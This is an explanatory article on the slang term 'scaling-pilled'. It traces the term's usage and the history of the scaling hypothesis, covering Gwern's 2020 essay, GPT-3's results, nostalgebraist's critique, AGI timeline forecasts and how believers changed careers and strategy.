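# "Scaling-pilled": the label for people who accept the scaling hypothesis in AI

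## What "scaling-pilled" means and where the word appears

"Scaling-pilled" is an informal adjective for someone who has come to accept the scaling hypothesis in artificial intelligence and acts on it. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple neural networks become generally intelligent once they are large enough and have trained on enough data with enough computing power. Some speakers say "scale-pilled" instead. Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google, gave a typical example in March 2024 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*. Explaining why he had moved from robotics to large models, he said he had read an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern and "got completely scaling-pilled".

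### Loss, compute and scaling laws

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers called parameters. A language model is a neural network that predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece, given the words so far. GPT-3, which the company OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters. "Compute" is the amount of calculation used to train or run such a model.

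"Loss" measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which Douglas had read, gives rough figures for it. A program guessing at random needs 8 bits of information to pin down each character of text. One that has learned only how often letters and spaces occur needs about 5. People need roughly 0.7.

When researchers train a series of models of different sizes and plot the loss of each, the points tend to fall along a smooth curve. This regularity is a scaling law. Usually it is a power law, which for compute has the form

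loss ≈ a × C^(−α)

where C is compute and a and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. *Scaling Laws*, a short entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists similar relations for the number of parameters, the size of the training set and the number of training steps.

The exponent α is very small. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* discusses a graph in which halving the loss, from 6 to 3, takes a million times more compute. That implies an α of about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11 percent. People draw opposite conclusions from curves like this. Forethought stresses the extreme diminishing returns, while Gwern was struck that the curve had not bent by GPT-3 and that governments and large companies could afford to scale much further.

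Under either reading, a scaling law measures only prediction error, so it doesn't show what a model with a given loss will be able to do. In *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*, a spring 2022 interview on The Inside View, Caballero, a master's student at the Montreal institute Mila and a well-known enthusiast for scaling, called the loss "upstream" and performance on useful tasks "downstream". He said most people knew how to predict the first but wanted to predict the second. In his essay two years earlier, Gwern had answered "I don't know" to the question of what new abilities another 30 percent drop in loss would bring, and added that he was aware of nobody who did.

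Douglas offered Patel one mechanism by which a small drop in loss could produce a sudden new ability. Suppose a job consists of ten steps and a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time. It finishes the whole job about 35 percent of the time, which is useless for most purposes. At 99 percent per step, it finishes about 90 percent of the time. A modest improvement in loss might raise per-step reliability that much, and a user would then see a new ability where a researcher sees a slightly lower point on a familiar curve. This is a reason to take small drops in loss seriously, but it doesn't guarantee that the next drop will bring a similar improvement in reliability.

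The scaling hypothesis has a strong and a weak version. Gwern defines the strong version as the view that, once researchers have a network design that keeps working as it grows, they can simply train larger and larger networks and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally", because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks and so much data. In 2020 he ascribed the weak version to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. He thought people there believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, would require them to find the right algorithms module by module, roughly matching the modules of a mammalian brain. On this view, compute helps with the search, but researchers still have to invent each module before they can scale it up.

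### The suffix

The "-pilled" part comes from *The Matrix* (1999), in which the hero must choose between a blue pill, which will return him to a comfortable illusion, and a red pill, which will show him the world as it is. Men's-rights and far-right forums used "red-pilled" to describe a person who had adopted their politics and believed other people couldn't see the truth. Other internet users then began attaching "-pilled" to all kinds of words. *ai-pilled origins* (eonist, 2026), an informal GitHub note and not an authority on etymology, gives the same derivation and offers "Nintendo-pilled" as an example of the general use.

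Gwern's essay uses a plainer phrase, describing people who "believe in" the scaling hypothesis. "Scaling-pilled" adds that the person changed their mind, and suggests that the new belief has changed their other opinions too. When Douglas finished the essay, for example, his next thought was that "clearly" the way to solve robotics was to scale up large models trained on several kinds of data, though a curve of text-prediction loss doesn't show that this would work for robots.

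The engineer Samuel Albanie tells the same story in religious terms. At the end of 2025 he wrote that "every engineer must walk the road to Damascus in their own time", in a passage that *The compute theory of everything* (2026) reproduces. In his view, engineers have to be shocked by what scale does in a field they know too well to be easily impressed, and hearing other people discuss the idea is not enough.

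The shock can also come gradually. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, recorded in August 2024, the pseudonymous Gwern Branwen recalled being "super skeptical" of the argument in the 2000s and then watching results accumulate for years. He said there was "no real eureka moment", but he also described opening the GPT-3 paper, seeing one chart and thinking "we are living in the scaling world". The suffix "-pilled" comes from a film about waking up, so it fits his memory of the chart better than his memory of being persuaded over years.

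The term is also partly self-mocking, since people who call themselves scaling-pilled are knowingly borrowing a word from conspiracy-minded parts of the internet. The same humour produced a line of shirts printed with the slogan "scale is all you need" and the news that AGI is coming. Caballero told The Inside View that a colleague had already sold more than ten of them to the AI company Anthropic, and called this the ultimate way to fund a supercomputer. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the scaling hypothesis, cites the shirt in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* as evidence of how popular the idea had become.

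### The dated record

The word is closely tied to one essay but does not appear in it, and its early history is surprisingly thinly documented. The earliest use found is from an online exchange in 2022, two years after GPT-3. A reader asked Gwern whether he would now consider DeepMind, Google Brain (then Google's other AI laboratory) or FAIR, Facebook's AI laboratory, to be fully "scale-pilled". Gwern replied that the two Google laboratories had moved enormously towards scaling, but that he knew too little about their internal affairs to say whether they were fully "scale-pilled". He also wrote that "one could not call FAIR scaling-pilled". His reply therefore used both spellings, with no difference in meaning. The reader had used the word first, without explaining it, which suggests that it was already in circulation, and nothing indicates that Gwern coined it.

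His verdict on FAIR is the most informative of the early uses because it shows that a laboratory had to train big models out of conviction to earn the label. He granted that FAIR's researchers were doing strongly scaling-oriented work on large new computing clusters. But he withheld the label because he thought they were coming to this work grudgingly, while their most prominent scientist, Yann LeCun, scoffed at scaling and proposed elaborately engineered alternatives.

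Douglas's remark comes next, in an episode from 2024, according to its sequel, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025). Later in 2024, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed two people who follow the chip industry, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis and Jon Y of the YouTube channel Asianometry. The host opened by asking what Xi Jinping would do if he were "scaling-pilled". Dylan Patel used the shorter form: "China just clearly is still not scale-pilled in my view." He went on to explain that he saw no push to gather the country's scattered AI chips into one place.

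These uses are few and come from a small circle of people who read and interview one another, so they do not support any claim about how common the word is. Douglas uses it to describe his own conversion. Gwern and Dylan Patel apply it to laboratories and a government, where nobody can observe a conversion, so they are judging whether the people in charge will stake serious resources on scale.

### Three beliefs under one label

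"Scaling-pilled" can mean believing that the scaling laws hold, that the strong scaling hypothesis is true, or that AGI will arrive soon. People often hold these beliefs together, but none of them implies another.

By 2026, few people dispute the scaling laws. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Beren, 2026) observes that people now treat them as obvious and almost trivial, and that the whole AI industry is built on them, though it argues that scaling is less simple in practice. If "scaling-pilled" meant only accepting these laws, the label would fit nearly everyone in the industry and be useless.

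The strong hypothesis claims more. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2021) broke the enthusiasts' argument into steps to show where the additional claim enters. The first step is that loss will keep falling with scale. A later one, which again concerns the gap between upstream and downstream, is that falling loss makes models "smarter" fast enough to matter. In a reply, janus, a reader from the enthusiasts' camp, agreed that this was a crux. Nostalgebraist predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. That prediction has held up poorly, but a person can still accept every published scaling law without accepting the later step.

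A milder case is Ilya Sutskever, whom Gwern named in 2020 among the true believers at OpenAI. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, he now expects another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference to AI models but not to transform what they can do. Whether he is still scaling-pilled depends on whether the word means believing that more scale will improve models or that it will transform them.

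People who accept the scaling hypothesis can disagree about when AGI will arrive, because a date also depends on how much scale is required and how quickly money and chips will supply it. Caballero, who promoted the "scale is all you need" shirt, told The Inside View in 2022 that his median estimate for AGI was 2040, with a 10 percent chance by about 2035. He said the estimate depended mostly on compute. Gwern, just as convinced about scaling, suggested to Patel in 2024 that 2028 was a good year to plan around. Under the weak hypothesis, as Gwern described it in 2020, DeepMind would need perhaps another decade or two, until somewhere between 2030 and 2040. Caballero's timeline therefore overlapped with that of a laboratory that supposedly doubted pure scale.

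### Neighbouring labels

"AGI-pilled" describes people who expect AGI, whatever method they think will produce it. *The Three AI Pills*, an essay that sorts people by what they expect from AI, says that to be "AI pilled" is to take seriously what AI can already do, to be "AGI pilled" is to think it will do a lot more, and to be "ASI pilled" (the S is for "super") is to think it will do approximately everything better than you within a natural lifetime. None of these definitions mentions scale. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an investor's article about work in 2026, an interviewee who advised anyone expecting AGI soon to join a leading AI laboratory said, "I'm definitely more AGI-pilled than when I joined."

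The conversation about China and chips includes "AGI-pilled" and "AI-pilled" as well as "scale-pilled". The host, Patel, asked who the most "AGI-pilled" people in the semiconductor supply chain were. His guest Dylan Patel called the US Commerce Department of 2022 "AI-pilled" because its export rules aimed to keep China's AI behind America's. He was praising the department for seeing that AI mattered. When he complained that China was not "scale-pilled", he was talking about what a government should do with its chips.

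The third related idea takes its name from "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that, over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use growing compute had repeatedly beaten methods that relied on researchers' built-in knowledge of a problem. The AI safety textbook from CeSIA points out that the lesson does not rule out all engineering. The textbook's example is the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, which people designed without building in any specific knowledge of language, and which improves as compute and data grow.

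A "bitter lesson pilled" researcher would be one who applies Sutton's test when choosing between methods. Because the test is advice about how to do research, a person could follow it while believing that today's networks are the wrong thing to scale. That belief is much harder to reconcile with Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis.

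## GPT-3 and Gwern's case for scaling, 2020 to 2021

### GPT-3 as a test of scale

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released about a year earlier. The two designs were nearly the same. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) lists one notable change to the architecture, a sparser pattern of attention to earlier text in some layers. Otherwise, OpenAI made the network bigger and trained it for longer on more text from more sources. Training took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, which is about ten years' work for a machine doing 10^15 calculations a second.

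GPT-3 was so similar to GPT-2 that it served as a test of scale. If it could do things that GPT-2 couldn't, the reason was probably scale rather than a new algorithm.

Until then, researchers usually fine-tuned a language model for a particular job, training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put between 10 and 100 solved examples into the prompt and let GPT-3 continue the text, without changing any of its parameters. This is few-shot learning, which Gwern calls meta-learning. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4 percent with this method, compared with the previous record of 68 percent. Shortly before, another research group had noticed that doubling a model's size gained only 1.5 percent on LAMBADA, and had concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path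 forward".

GPT-3 did less well on other tests. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it scored 29.9 percent, while a fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters scored 36.6 percent. It also did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

GPT-3 could learn from examples in its prompt, though nobody had designed it to. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes this kind of learning as "mostly absent" in GPT-2. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI had seen weak signs of it in that model, guessed that it would grow with scale, and trained GPT-3 to find out.

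### From sceptic to believer

In his interview with Patel, Gwern traced the argument he had doubted in the 2000s to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They held that once computers matched the brain's processing power, researchers would find algorithms to match, and that AI would make no progress until then. This seemed to Gwern like magical thinking, because good algorithms took deep insight and buying a bigger computer wouldn't produce them.

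Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, kept updating these extrapolations on his blog, and Gwern kept reading them. AlexNet, an image-recognition network that a graduate student had trained on two consumer graphics cards, appeared in 2012. Gwern wondered whether it was an isolated success or the start of what Moravec had predicted. Over the next few years he watched the datasets and models grow and their uses multiply. GPT-2 shook him, and he saw GPT-3 as "the crucial test" because, if scaling was bogus, a model that much larger should have produced a dull paper.

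Gwern had not expected GPT-3 to support the scaling hypothesis so clearly. He wrote in 2020 that several large models released after GPT-2 had looked to him like evidence that the scaling curve was starting to bend, and that he had thought further scaling might be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had nearly twice that many parameters and was still on the curve. Because the result went against his forecast, he can't simply have read his existing belief into it.

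By 2020 Gwern had also adopted Moravec's explanation for AI's decades of disappointment, which was that researchers had never had enough compute to find out which ideas worked. One of Gwern's examples is the computer scientist Peter Norvig, who built a neural network as a graduate student around 1981, ran it for about two days on a real problem and gave up when it failed to learn. Gwern estimated that a single 2020 graphics processor could do the same amount of calculation in under a millisecond.

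Gwern wrote his case for scaling because the immediate reaction to GPT-3 annoyed him. He told Patel that people on Twitter were saying the GPT-3 paper showed how badly scaling worked, since the model didn't even hold the record on many tests. Opinion began to shift once people could try the model. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report, records that participants found it remarkable that the model's abilities came merely from more parameters and data.

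### Why predicting text might require reasoning

Gwern's central argument is about what a language model must learn to keep lowering its loss. Learning how often letters and spaces occur only lowers the loss from 8 bits per character to about 5. Learning which words exist, and how plurals and punctuation work, lowers it to 3 or 4, though the output is still correctly spelled gibberish. The model then learns which words tend to appear together, such as "Washington" after "Jefferson", and the loss falls below 3. At about 2 bits, whole sentences begin to make sense. Between 1 and 2, a sample can pass for human writing for a few sentences before it contradicts itself, for example by describing a dead character as alive.

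By then the model has exhausted the easy patterns, and each further improvement is tiny. A model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses. Keeping track of who is alive, or knowing that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt, gains even less. People still predict text better, at roughly 0.7 bits per character. Gwern argues that a model can close this gap only by learning what people rely on, including logic, common sense and an understanding of other people's motives. He based these illustrative stages on watching small networks learn to predict text one character at a time.

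This argument describes what a near-perfect predictor would have to know. It doesn't show that training will produce one, as Gwern acknowledged. He had long felt that the argument was like a magic trick, because many methods are intelligent in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe. Language models might have needed more text than exists, or stopped improving once they had learned the surface patterns. GPT-3 changed his mind because neither had happened.

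He also suggested why a large network would learn general rules instead of memorising its training text. A general method for addition takes up as much space in a network as tens of thousands of memorised sums, so memorising is easier on a small dataset. The internet contains far too many sums for that. The memorised list would have to grow with the number of examples, while the general method stays the same size and eventually takes less space. Gwern thought the same pressure had produced few-shot learning, because a model trained on thousands of slightly different tasks does better by learning how to pick up a task than by memorising each one.

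Some of his evidence came from video games. Agents trained on hundreds of levels of a game learned each level separately and got worse at other levels, but agents trained on thousands began to handle levels they had never seen. This fits his explanation, though it doesn't establish that GPT-3 learned arithmetic in the same way. He offered the explanation as a suggestion, and researchers in the area still disagreed about the basics.

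### The curve and the cost

The best evidence that scaling would keep working had appeared a few months before GPT-3. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss followed power laws in model size, data and compute, some of them across more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network mattered little; varying its width-to-depth ratio by a factor of 40 changed loss only slightly. Brown and colleagues then extended the compute trend by another two orders of magnitude with GPT-3 and its smaller versions, and found little or no departure from it.

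Gwern thought that even recurrent networks, an older design, would probably have worked, and that transformers were mainly more efficient. But Kaplan and colleagues found that the type of network made some difference. One kind of recurrent network did as well as transformers on tokens early in a passage but fell behind on later ones, which is a real weakness for a system that has to learn from a long prompt.

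Money was not yet an obstacle to training larger models. Gwern estimated that GPT-3 cost around $5 million to train, and that a model a hundred times larger would cost at most about 1% as much as the Manhattan Project. He called the gap between the compute people could afford and the compute they were using a "hardware overhang".

### What the formula predicts

To estimate how far the trend might go, Gwern used the curve that fits the GPT-3 family of models:

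loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is compute in petaflop/s-days. For GPT-3, C is 3,640, which gives a loss of about 1.73. With a thousand times more compute the loss is about 1.24, or 28 percent lower. Multiplying C by ten always multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), which is 0.895, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 10 percent of whatever loss is left.

Gwern compared this with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 but made a mistake. He wrote that GPT-3 had "halved" the loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second, from the formula, is in nats. He got the first from GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, which means that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. The base-2 logarithm of 10 gives a loss of 3.32 bits, and the natural logarithm gives the same loss as 2.30 nats. The law that Kaplan and colleagues found for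 model size also gives about 2.30 nats for a model as big as GPT-2. GPT-3 therefore cut the loss by about a quarter.

Even that figure is approximate, because the 2.30 comes from web pages that Reddit users linked to and the 1.73 from GPT-3's broader mixture of text. Brown and colleagues did test both models on some of the same material. On the Penn Tree Bank, a standard collection of older text, perplexity fell from 35.8 to 20.5, a 16 percent drop in loss. On LAMBADA it fell from 8.63 to 3.00, a 49 percent drop in loss, but LAMBADA tests only the prediction of the last word of each passage.

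On balance, the correction helps Gwern's case. If the drop from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was about a quarter, then the 28 percent drop he expected from another thousandfold increase in compute would be a step of similar size. By his own figures, it would have been a much smaller step than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

Gwern's human benchmark also has a problem with units. Kaplan and colleagues counted 4.3 characters per token in their dataset. At that rate, 1.73 nats per token is about 0.58 bits per character, already below the 0.7 that Gwern gives for people. Yet in a footnote he guesses that GPT-3 makes about twice the error of a person, and that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times more compute. The human figures are old, vary widely (Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate ran from 0.6 to 1.3 bits), and come from different texts, so they can't establish that GPT-3 had overtaken people or how much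 further a model must go to match human understanding.

The extrapolation to 1.24 is risky because it goes past the point where Kaplan and colleagues warned that their laws contradict each other, at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and 1.7 nats per token, give or take a factor of ten. Beyond that point, the law for compute predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows, given how slowly they expected datasets to grow. Nostalgebraist examined this conflict at length in *the scaling inconsistency*. GPT-3 was already close to that point, and Gwern made his forecast conditional on the curve continuing past it. DeepMind's Chinchilla work later revised the assumption about data growth.

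The formula does not predict which abilities a lower loss will bring, and Gwern pointed out that even GPT-3's scores on the standard tests would not have led anyone to expect its jokes and parodies. Kaplan and colleagues compared the problem to economic growth, where the smooth total doesn't show which inventions are behind it. Epoch AI's later *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* found that compute predicts average scores across many tests moderately well, and scores on individual tasks less well.

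### Nostalgebraist's objection

Nostalgebraist had also used these models heavily, and had run a Tumblr bot on a series of them. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, written in July 2021 and published unfinished that November, the blogger set out the enthusiasts' argument as four premises:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data.
2. It might keep falling until the model has learned every pattern in text, however difficult.
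3. A model that had learned every pattern would have a large share of all human abilities, since it could write an advanced mathematics textbook or play every part in a debate between leading economists.
4. Falling loss makes models smarter fast enough to matter.

Nostalgebraist accepted everything except the claim about speed. A model might become noticeably smarter with ten times more compute, or only with 10^100 times more. The abilities people care about might also depend on final reductions in loss that are too small to measure. The enthusiasts' only evidence about speed was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, which nostalgebraist considered poor evidence.

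One problem was that a prompt tests both whether a model can do a task and whether it can guess which task the tester has in mind, and larger models get better at both. After fine-tuning, BERT-Large, an earlier model about 500 times smaller, did roughly as well as GPT-3 on most of the tasks where Brown and colleagues had compared the two. Either GPT-3 had abilities that the prompts failed to bring out, or the extra size had improved it very little.

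Few-shot learning also looked less impressive on inspection. Nobody learns French from a hundred translated sentences, so GPT-3 must have known French already. Experiments by the enthusiast janus had suggested that the examples mostly showed that the user wanted a translation. In a reply to the post, janus reported a similar result for sorting lists of five numbers. GPT-3 succeeded 28 percent of the time with a plain description of the task, 50 percent with ten examples, and 76 percent with no examples when the prompt looked like programming documentation. Scale had given GPT-3 an ability to sort that a tester relying on examples would have underestimated.

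After reading tens of thousands of samples, it seemed to nostalgebraist that bigger models made the same absurd mistakes less often. GPT-3 had written a Harry Potter plot in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up in the hospital wing, and nostalgebraist expected GPT-4 to do this "a little less often". Janus replied with the argument about many-step tasks that Douglas later gave Patel.

Evidence against the forecast of smooth progress appeared before the post was published. In a note added that November, nostalgebraist acknowledged early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, in which performance on some tasks jumped suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. The broader forecast, that larger models would be useful but "banal" and that little would come of their abstract reasoning, has held up less well, since language models now write substantial software and prove new theorems.

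Nostalgebraist was more perceptive about what was missing. In the exchange with janus, Nostalgebraist described human reasoning as a babbler that produces ideas and a critic that throws most of them out, and noted that GPT-3 had no way to take back a bad sentence. Developers have since made great progress by getting models to work through a problem at length before answering, partly through further training after pretraining. The prediction about what language models would be able to do was therefore wrong, but today's models don't prove that more pretraining alone would have produced the same abilities.

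### Who would follow OpenAI

Gwern was much less optimistic about other laboratories than about the technology. He doubted that many organisations would change their approach because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race. By late October 2020, five months after the paper, he could not name a comparable model larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters and predated GPT-3.

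Gwern thought Google's laboratories had the chips, money and people to scale, and lacked only the conviction. He considered Google Brain too focused on products, and willing to build very large models mainly when they might improve something like Google Translate. He described DeepMind as believing the weak scaling hypothesis. He thought it was in no hurry, because Google funded it and rivals would struggle to copy a system built from so many separate parts. OpenAI, he argued, couldn't beat DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it had little to lose by betting the company on scale.

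The forecast proved wrong within two years. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute. According to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), Microsoft and Nvidia trained a model with 530 billion parameters on 270 billion tokens, slightly fewer than GPT-3 was trained on, and it beat GPT-3 on LAMBADA by less than one percentage point. Rivals were building models larger than GPT-3 before they knew how much data such models need.

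Gwern had underestimated how persuasive a public result would be, even though his essay quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's remark that the one real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built. GPT-3 revealed the equivalent secret about language models. Gwern has since added a note, dated October 2025, answering "Roughly, yes" to the essay's question of whether GPT-3 would set off an arms race.

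In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022), Branwen wrote that critics had first called GPT-3 a disappointment, then called its success obvious, and then complained that scaling was mere engineering. He wrote that DeepMind and Google Brain were now prioritising scale. He still regarded the scaling hypothesis as a minority view among researchers, many of them "extremely hostile", and worried that a few wrong people in the wrong jobs could hold scaling back.

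He expected video generation to advance quickly over the following two years and thought automated mathematics might be close to a breakthrough. He also expected the largest companies to keep their models from the public for fear of bad publicity. He later called this his most important error, because ChatGPT's success at the end of 2022 panicked them into releasing their own. He predicted no major progress on self-driving cars from the established companies, which he thought were too cautious and too attached to their existing systems, and suggested that the breakthrough might come from "a brash scaling-pilled startup".

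## What people changed once they accepted it

### From a curve to a date

To get from the scaling hypothesis to a date for AGI, a believer has to guess how much more compute is enough and how fast the largest training runs will grow. If compute must rise by a factor F, and it grows g-fold each year, the wait is

years = log F ÷ log g

A thousandfold increase in training compute takes about ten years at 2× a year, five at 4× and three at 10×. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports growth of 4.1× a year since 2010 for the most notable models, which is closest to the five-year case. For someone who thinks AGI needs a millionfold increase, each of these times doubles.

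If compute grows 4× a year and better algorithms also halve the compute needed for a given result each year, the effect is the same as 8× growth, and the wait for a thousandfold increase falls from five years to a little over three. But Branwen warned in 2022 that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would set chip progress back by at least several years, and that forecasts of AGI in 2029 would then no longer hold.

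### The hardware overhang

The formula assumes steady growth, but after GPT-3 some believers expected a jump. In July 2020, Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher, made the case for expecting one in a LessWrong post, *Are We in an AI Overhang?* He described an overhang as a period when people could already build transformative AI but haven't, because nobody has realised it's possible. When somebody realises it, the resulting AI is much more capable than anyone expected.

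His case rested on budgets. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $15 million, including labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital projects, so any of them could put $1 billion into a model 100 times larger as soon as its executives wanted to. At a growth rate of 4× a year, a hundredfold increase takes more than three years, but a company using up an overhang could make it in one step.

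Jones also considered limits on data and chips. A model trained with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would need about 10 trillion tokens of text. He thought people could find that much, since the world's books alone contain more than 10 trillion words. Chips were a tighter limit. He estimated that GPT-3 had used about 1 percent of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so a project a hundred times larger would take a whole quarter's supply.

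Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies like Google and Facebook within months. Nine months later there were none, and he called his own post "shrill". He still believed in the overhang, but said convincing the people with the budgets was "apparently much harder than I thought", and added that he wasn't unhappy about it. Google's PaLM, a year later, also fell far short of a hundredfold increase. Jones was probably right that the companies could afford much larger models, but he wrongly assumed that their executives would be as impressed by GPT-3 as he was.

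### Shorter timelines

In his 2024 interview, Branwen said that between 2005 and 2010 he had expected AGI "well past like 2050", near enough that he might live to see it. After AlexNet in 2012, his estimate fell by about two years every year. If he meant that the expected date itself moved, a forecast of 2052 made in 2012 would have become 2028 by 2024. He suggested planning around 2028.

This is an average from memory, and his views changed less steadily than that. He thought people had become too excited about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. When similar systems failed to solve hard problems outside games, he wondered whether he had overreacted too, until the GPT models removed that doubt.

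Branwen's 2028 date is also more a planning assumption than a forecast. He reasoned that if AGI might arrive in about three years, he could describe a project clearly and leave the work to an AI. If AGI turned out to be late, he could do the work himself and would have lost little. He now tries to take on a project only if he would enjoy it whatever AI can do, if he is doing just the part that needs a human, or if it records something no AI could work out later, such as his own preferences. He also writes to influence future models, since developers train them on text from the internet.

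Jones changed more abruptly. After GPT-3 he dropped everything to move into AI safety, and in 2021 he said he knew of nobody else who had done the same, even in circles where he would have expected it. He had assumed his reaction was typical but concluded that it was an outlier.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI and when somebody could afford it. Her "biological anchors" forecast based the compute estimate on comparisons with biology, for example with all the calculation a human brain does while growing up. She then projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, and arrived at a median date of around 2050. In 2022 she revised her median to about 2040.

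A later review found that most of her inputs had held up but that she had badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which made the growth rate in her formula too low. The only study available at the time gave too low a figure, and she rounded it down. Another critic suspected that social pressure had also pushed her towards a respectable-sounding date, and pointed out that her 2022 update gave about five reasons for a shorter timeline, none of which was simply a higher figure for algorithmic progress. That suspicion is very hard to test, but the update does show that a reasonable person could have set several of the model's inputs differently in 2020.

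### A change of career

Sholto Douglas studied robotics as an undergraduate, failed to get into the graduate programmes he wanted and joined the consulting firm McKinsey. He told Patel in *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken* that he worked on his own research from 10pm to 2am most nights and for at least six hours a day at weekends. Much of it was about robots until he read Gwern's essay and turned to scaling up large models.

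Douglas needed chips to train such models, and he got access to Google's through its programme for researchers. He also needed to know how to split the work among the chips efficiently, so he asked questions online. James Bradbury, then an engineer at Google, got in touch because he had thought he already knew everyone in the world who was asking such questions. Google hired Douglas, who later understood this to be an experiment in pairing somebody very enthusiastic with some of its best engineers. He went on to work on Google's Gemini models.

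Douglas gives much of the credit to persistence and to his mentors. His story may also be unrepresentative, because people who read the same essay and got nowhere don't get interviewed on podcasts. But the belief did lead him to practise training big models efficiently, at night, while he worked as a consultant. Few people outside the large laboratories were learning to do this, so he could stand out.

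Accepting scaling could also make earlier work look wasted. Branwen had been very interested in automated architecture search, in which computers try many network designs to find better ones. By 2022 he thought it had wasted compute that would have been better used to enlarge a standard model.

### Scaling for the sake of safety

Some of the people who scaled GPT-3 said they were doing it to make AI safer. Dario Amodei, who co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, wanted to use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare a model's answers and further training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. In a later conversation with his colleague Chris Olah, Amodei said the whole reason for scaling was that "the models weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". Olah added that Amodei's safety team had done the scaling work partly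 because it thought forecasting AI trends would get its safety concerns taken seriously.

The journalist Karen Hao describes a third argument in her history of OpenAI. Amodei told colleagues that the company should scale its language model as fast as possible but hold back its release, and use the lead time to make the model safe. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer. Some colleagues preferred to scale gradually, which they thought would be more scientific and predictable.

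These reasons justify different amounts of scaling. RLHF needed a model that could hold a meaningful conversation. Forecasting needed a series of models of different sizes, and those in the original scaling-law study were all far smaller than GPT-3. Only the argument about a lead justifies building the biggest possible model as soon as possible, and it works only if rivals don't follow. OpenAI published both the scaling laws and the GPT-3 results, which made it easier for rivals to follow.

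After leaving OpenAI, Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. In a 2023 statement of its views, quoted at length in *Just Pivot to AI*, the company said that many of its staff had thought very rapid progress likely since they discovered scaling laws in 2019. At that time they could still name five possible "walls" to progress: handling several kinds of data, logical reasoning, speed of learning, transferring skills between tasks, and long-term memory. By 2023 they thought several had fallen, including the first two. They also noted that training a model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so spending had plenty of room to grow.

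The list is useful because it includes ways the belief could have proved wrong. But an AI company has an interest in saying that the obstacles are being overcome, and the statement has no test for when one has been overcome.

### Keeping quiet

People who feared AGI and believed in scaling had a reason not to persuade anyone else. In the discussion under Jones's 2020 post, Gwern explained why he thought other laboratories wouldn't follow OpenAI. When one reader planned to share the comment more widely, another objected that it amounted to a persuasive case for other groups to compete with OpenAI. Someone replied that any technology executive could wonder why a competitor had a capability their own company lacked. A third reader doubted that this would be enough, since carmakers had been slow to switch to electric cars even though they had known for years that the future was electric.

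*Just Pivot to AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there was little point in staying quiet about the scaling hypothesis once ChatGPT had convinced Meta's researchers and started an arms race. Its author had previously told people not to work on AI at all, because any impressive project might convince more people of the hypothesis. The post calls the hypothesis a "Thielian secret", after the investor Peter Thiel's idea of an important truth that few people accept, even though the evidence for it had been public for years. After ChatGPT, the author thought it was worthwhile to build "cool AI projects" and try to steer the technology, although advancing capabilities at OpenAI or Anthropic was probably still bad.

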